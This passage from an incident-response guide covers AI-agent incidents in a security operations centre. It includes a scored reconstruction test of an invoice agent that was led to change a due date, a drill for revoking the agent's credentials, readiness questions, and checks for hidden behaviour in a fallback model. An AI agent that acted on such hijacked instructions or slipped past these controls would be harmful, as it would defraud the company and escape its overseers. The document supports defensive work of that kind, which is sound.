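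The agent may not behave as planned, so the test lead should compare the two sets of copies and correct the answer sheet if necessary. The lead should not take the answers from the logs, because the team is testing the logs.

Two analysts receive a single alert that the due date on T-17 has changed. They have two hours and may use the logs, the agent inventory and any analysis tools they would use in a real incident, but they may not question the clerk, the engineers or the agent. Every answer must cite a record. They must hand in the list of credentials after 30 minutes, because responders in a real incident would need it to cut off access.

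| Question | Planted answer | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent? | The clerk, through the help-desk agent | Names both | Names only the help-desk agent |
| What did it read? | The clerk's request and the contract with 45-day terms | Gives both, with the terms at the time | Names the contract but not its terms |
| What did it change? | The due date on T-17, from 1 to 16 December; T-18 is unchanged | Gives both dates and the state of T-18 | Gives only the change to T-17 |
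| Which credentials did it use? | A token for svc-invoice and the clerk's delegated token | Names both within 30 minutes | Names one, or both late |
| What remains unknown? | Whether another machine fetched the agent's key that day | States this and names the missing log | Notices only that a log is missing |

The scorer deducts a point for each statement the analysts present as fact without support in the records, even if the statement is correct. Language models often guessed correctly without sufficient evidence in the tests by Yun and colleagues, and people can do the same.

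The individual errors are more useful than the total out of ten. If the analysts report 60-day terms, they probably opened the current contract because the harness hadn't saved the text that the agent read. If they name only the help-desk agent, the logs may not link the two runs.

The test doesn't measure detection, because the analysts start with an alert. A perfect score on one short run is also weak evidence of how the team would handle an intrusion with thousands of actions. Later rounds should use new facts and different analysts, with the run hidden in a full day of the agent's ordinary work.

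### A live drill

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually tests one specific function in a single organisation. *Incident response drills*, by the US government technology team 18F, describes a safe one in which engineers put a fake key in a code repository, then practise replacing that service's keys in a development environment. A SOC can likewise start with a test copy of its agent and move to the working agent once the test copy passes.

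To run the drill on the working invoice agent, the company should choose a quiet morning and have clerks ready to check bills by hand. An engineer prepares a replacement key beforehand so that the 16:00 payments aren't delayed if the drill runs over. The drill lead then tells the on-call analyst that the agent's key has leaked, and starts a timer.

The analyst lists the agent's credentials, pauses the agent and revokes its access. The drill lead then tries the old key and an old token on every connected service, and records the revocation as complete only when every service rejects both. Service is restored once the agent has correctly checked an ordinary bill using its new key and a clerk has dealt with any unfinished bills.

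The drill lead should check for side effects again the next morning, after the overnight jobs have run. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which operational exercises revealed errors that discussions had not.

### The nine SANS questions

SANS drew up nine readiness questions from the Hugging Face intrusion. The right-hand column suggests how a SOC could check each answer.

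| Subject | Question, in short | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would a slow attack along several paths, starting at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, get anyone paged within an hour? | Send harmless test signals at that time |
| Investigation | How soon could the team produce a reliable timeline if a weekend brought more evidence than it normally reviews in a quarter? | Run a large reconstruction test |
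| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Time the search |
| Credentials | How long would replacing every credential take, and when did the team last do it for real? | Extend the live drill |
| Model access | If a model provider refused the evidence, could the team switch without a new purchase? | Analyse saved attack logs with the fallback model |
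| Agent privilege | Do the limits on agents' privileges actually constrain them? | Attempt a forbidden action in a test copy |
| Artifact integrity | Could the company prove that nobody had altered its software and files? | Compare them with independently stored fingerprints |
| Vendor incident | Does the plan cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test? | Discuss whom to call, what to request and what customers are owed |
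| Exercising | Has the team rehearsed two or more serious incidents at once? | Add a second incident to the discussion exercise |

### Do exercises predict performance?

Nobody has shown that the SANS questions or In-Q-Tel's exercise predict how a team will handle a real incident. SANS calls its questions a "directional self-check, not an audit". They come from a single intrusion, and the page that lists them also promotes SANS courses. The published account of In-Q-Tel's exercise contains participants' and organisers' reflections but no measurements.

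Research on other exercises has a similar gap. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers and found that only three dealt with assessing participants. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) predicted only whether 23 student teams would complete particular tasks within the exercise itself. Given one completed task and one uncompleted task, its best model ranked the completed one higher about 80% of the time.

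Emergency medicine has slightly more evidence. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 relevant studies. Two examined later behaviour and three examined wider results. Skryabina and colleagues studied the response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which happened two months after the city's health services had held two major exercises. Of the 86 people who answered their survey, 79 had responded to the attack. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't, and interviews suggested that a recent exercise helped most.

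Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence, but it rests largely on people's own perceptions. The exercise participants may also have been better prepared from the start, since those at the discussion exercise were mainly commanders. It is reasonable to use exercises to find faults and teach people their roles, but not to use the scores to predict how a team will handle a real incident. A stronger test would compare teams' exercise scores with their later performance in unannounced simulated intrusions, like those CISA runs.

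### Measures that can mislead

A SOC can track some simple measures between exercises, but each can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with an owner | 47 of 50 listed agents is 94%, but with 200 unlisted agents that have no owner it is 19% | Compare the list with discovered agents; telephone some owners |
| Share of tool calls matched to a receiving-system event | A result of 99.5% on 200,000 calls leaves 1,000 unmatched, which could include every payment | Report payments and outside shares separately |
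| Time to list an agent's credentials | A two-minute answer may omit half of them | Add a harmless credential and see whether the list includes it |
| Time to revoke them | The analyst disables a key in four minutes, but an existing token works for another hour | Stop the clock when every service refuses the old credentials |

Because the matching measure starts from tool calls, it also misses a thief who uses the agent's key without making any. The SOC should also count events in the receiving systems that have no matching tool call.

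Averages can hide the most dangerous agent. If nine agents take five minutes to cut off and a payment agent takes six hours, the median is still five minutes. A department under pressure to meet a target of 100% ownership may also put one manager's name on every agent. The SOC should therefore report the slowest cut-off time and check a few ownership entries by hand.

### What should a small SOC do first?

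For a team of three analysts with little money for new products, a sensible order is:

1. **Keep the receiving systems' logs.** This comes first because nobody can recover a log that the company never kept, and the company may already pay for these logs.
2. **Document one powerful agent.** An agent that can pay, share or delete is the best choice, and the team needs its owner, scope and credentials for every later step.
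3. **Practise cutting that agent off.** An alert is of limited use if the responder can't stop the agent. A drill costs a morning of staff time.
4. **Fix paging, then add decoys.** SANS describes decoys as one of the cheapest detection methods with a strong signal, but their alerts have to reach someone at night.
5. **Record the agent's inputs and tool calls, then run the reconstruction test.** This takes more engineering work and helps only with the company's own agents, so it can wait until the team can contain an incident.
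6. **Arrange a model for large investigations.** SANS advises small teams to rent a model instead of buying hardware, and to approve the arrangement before an incident. They should also check the model for hidden behaviour, which Hugging Face's team had not done with its fallback. This comes last because people can investigate a small leak without one.

A separate AI console and an injection classifier can wait, because both would give three analysts more alerts to review. A company without its own agents can apply steps 2 and 3 to an ordinary service account.

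### Staffing and training

Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A team of three therefore needs an on-call rota or an outside monitoring firm for nights and weekends. The firm should have written authority to pause the agent, or it may have to wait for someone to wake up and approve the pause.

Johansen, in *Preparing IR for AI Incidents*, suggests that incident response also involve machine learning engineers, data scientists and the engineers who deploy software. Johansen's programme includes a monthly meeting where teams report which AI tools and data they use. It also includes a quarterly review to check whether anyone has used the incident plan in the past 90 days and whether new tools or threats have appeared.

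Before a full exercise, a team can hold a one-hour premortem. Participants imagine that an incident has happened, identify where the response plan failed, rank the failures by impact and fix the gaps. SANS also points to Protocol SIFT, a free framework that lets an analyst direct more than 200 forensic tools in plain language, though it is still a proof of concept.

A different analyst should lead each test, so that the team doesn't depend on its best investigator. The Manchester findings also support running short exercises every quarter rather than one large exercise a year, although nobody has compared the two schedules for AI incidents.

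### NIST's planned revisions

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the agency's May 2026 workshop and sets out its next steps. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans related guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents and suppliers, in addition to the possible two-part update of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61.

NIST may update its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, the origin of models and data, and forensic evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST may also update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information. A new community of interest would exchange lessons and could hold tabletop exercises.

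Much of the scope of NIST's AI update to SP 800-61 is undecided. In the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which incidents justify new guidance and what NIST should tell organisations when only the attacker uses AI. The new report calls the update a priority, but the road map has no deadlines, and the second and third revisions of SP 800-61 were thirteen years apart. A small SOC shouldn't wait for the update, because the team can rename log fields or reclassify cases later.
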